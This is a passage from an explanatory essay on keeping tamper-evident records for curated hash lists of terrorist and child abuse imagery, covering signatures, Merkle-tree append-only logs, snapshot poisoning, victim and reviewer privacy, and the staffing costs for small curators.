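A record is much less useful if someone can secretly rewrite it after a mistake is discovered. Digital signatures make this harder. When A03 approves the record, software combines the record's cryptographic hash with A03's secret key to produce a signature, which becomes invalid if someone later changes even one digit of a date.

The agencies recommend signatures that would resist a quantum computer. This is sensible for records that may need to stay reliable for decades, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today.

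A valid signature shows that someone with A03's key approved exactly this record, but not that A03 looked at the picture or that nobody had stolen the key. A03 could also sign a record today and date it last March. A signature on one record doesn't show whether someone has deleted other records.

### How a log shows that nobody has rewritten it

An append-only log guards against backdating and deletion. The curator records every event, including new entries, disputes and hash removals, as a new line at the end, and nobody edits or deletes earlier lines.

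Recipients need a way to check that the curator follows this rule. A Merkle tree, which can also commit a company to a secret list, lets them check a log without reading all of it. For a log of eight lines, A to H, software combines the lines' hashes in pairs (A with B, C with D and so on), then combines the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. The curator publishes the root.

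To prove that line C is in the log, the curator supplies three hashes:

1. The hash of D, which the person checking combines with the hash of C.
2. The combined hash of A and B, which the person adds to the previous result.
3. The combined hash of E, F, G and H, which completes the calculation.

If the final result equals the published root, C is in the log. Three hashes are enough because halving eight three times leaves one.

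In general, a proof for a log of *N* entries needs log₂ *N* hashes, rounded up, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20. At 32 bytes each, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries would take up about 34 million bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof.

The tree can also show that entries have only been added to the log, not changed or removed. If the log doubles to 2,097,152 entries, the new root is the hash of the old root and the root of the new half. The curator supplies the root of the new half, and anyone who kept the old root can confirm that the first million or so entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the log has grown by some other amount, the check takes a few more hashes.

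A dishonest curator could still show one log to companies and another to auditors, and both logs would pass these checks. People who receive the list therefore need to compare the roots they were given, as Apple planned to let iPhone users do.

Recipients also need proof that an entry is still on the list, not just that it was once added. The log keeps the line that added an entry even after a later line removes that entry, so a company could hold a valid proof for a hash that the curator withdrew last year. The curator can publish a second root for the current list to show which entries remain.

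### A perfect record of a wrong entry

With a log like this, Meta could have proved which reviewers added the Colombian police cartoon to its bank and on what day. But the log would not have kept the cartoon out, because it doesn't show whether they were right to add it.

Content credentials are signed details about who made a media file and how. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that these credentials alone are not enough to tell whether the content is true.

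Their Wikipedia example shows how a signature can even make bad data look better than it is. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month, on a known schedule. An attacker can make false edits just before the copy, too late for volunteers to correct them, and might poison as much as 6.5% of the site. A signature on that copy would prove that nobody had changed it since, but the copy would still contain the false edits.

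The agencies recommend copying articles in a random order, or first freezing edits long enough for people to review them. A curator could similarly hold new entries for a day before sending them out, except in an emergency such as a livestreamed attack.

Auditors also can't use the log to detect a record that was false from the start. If the curator writes "two reviewers" when only one person looked, the log will show only that nobody has changed those words. An auditor would probably have to interview the staff or re-examine the file to discover the truth.

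### Files that few people may look at

An auditor who doubts a record can open the source file for most data, but only people with legal authority can do this for child abuse images. The field naming the file's holder is especially important for these images because a qualified auditor needs it to find the file. If the holder later deletes the file, as members of GIFCT do, the record should give the date of deletion.

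To record a secret list of hashes in a public log without revealing them, the curator can hash each record together with a long random number and publish only the result. Outsiders can't test guesses about a record without the random number. An auditor given the record and the number can repeat the calculation and confirm that this is the record the curator logged.

### Contributors and victims who need privacy

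STIX lets creators stay anonymous by leaving out the creator field, which protects a victim who submits a picture but prevents the curator from finding other entries from the same person. A random code for each batch of submissions would be a better compromise, because it would show which hashes arrived together without recording anyone's name.

Keeping the same code for years would catch more repeat offenders, but it would also link a victim's submissions into a history that someone could steal. For members of the public, a code for each batch seems enough. Companies have less need for privacy and should give their names. Records should identify reviewers by staff code, as the model record does, because people who assess terrorist propaganda may face threats.

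A record can identify a victim even without the picture. A police case number, a date and the name of a small town may be enough for a neighbour to work out who the child is. Companies that receive the hash need only the legal ground, the dates, the number of reviewers and any disputes. A qualified auditor may need to see the full record.

Append-only logs make such leaks worse because nobody can remove a name once it is logged. The agencies accept that organisations may need to delete older material from an append-only database but don't explain how. One way is to keep the details and a random number in a separate database and log only a hash of the two. The curator can then delete both without breaking the tree, and the leftover hash reveals nothing. Auditors can't check a record after its details are deleted, so the curator should log who authorised the deletion.

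The record of a dispute should not name the user who appealed, because everyone who received it would learn that software had once matched that person's post with child abuse material. Recording which platform objected and what the curator decided is enough.

### The cost for a small curator

There is little evidence about how much time and money it takes to keep good records. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a trial in which the company used the standards to decide whether to approve datasets. IBM found that reviews became faster, but it gave no figures and acknowledged that other changes to its technology and procedures had contributed. IBM also helped write the standards, and it has specialist staff that a charity with a few reviewers would lack.

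The cryptography takes much less time than the staff work. An ordinary laptop can hash a million short records in seconds, but if a small curator adds 5,000 entries a year, an extra minute on each comes to about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Software can fill in the dates, the hash version and the reviewers' codes, so staff would spend most of that minute recording the legal ground.

Reconstructing the old records would be far harder. At ten minutes per record, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years for one person. IBM found that even for public datasets, information about origins is sometimes missing or wrong, and staff have to follow up by hand. For old abuse images, the reviewers may have left and the contributing company may have closed.

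A small curator should keep full records from now on and mark the origin of old entries as unknown. Staff can then investigate the old entries that match most often or are disputed. If 200 entries produce most of the matches, spending ten minutes on each would take about 33 hours, less than one working week.
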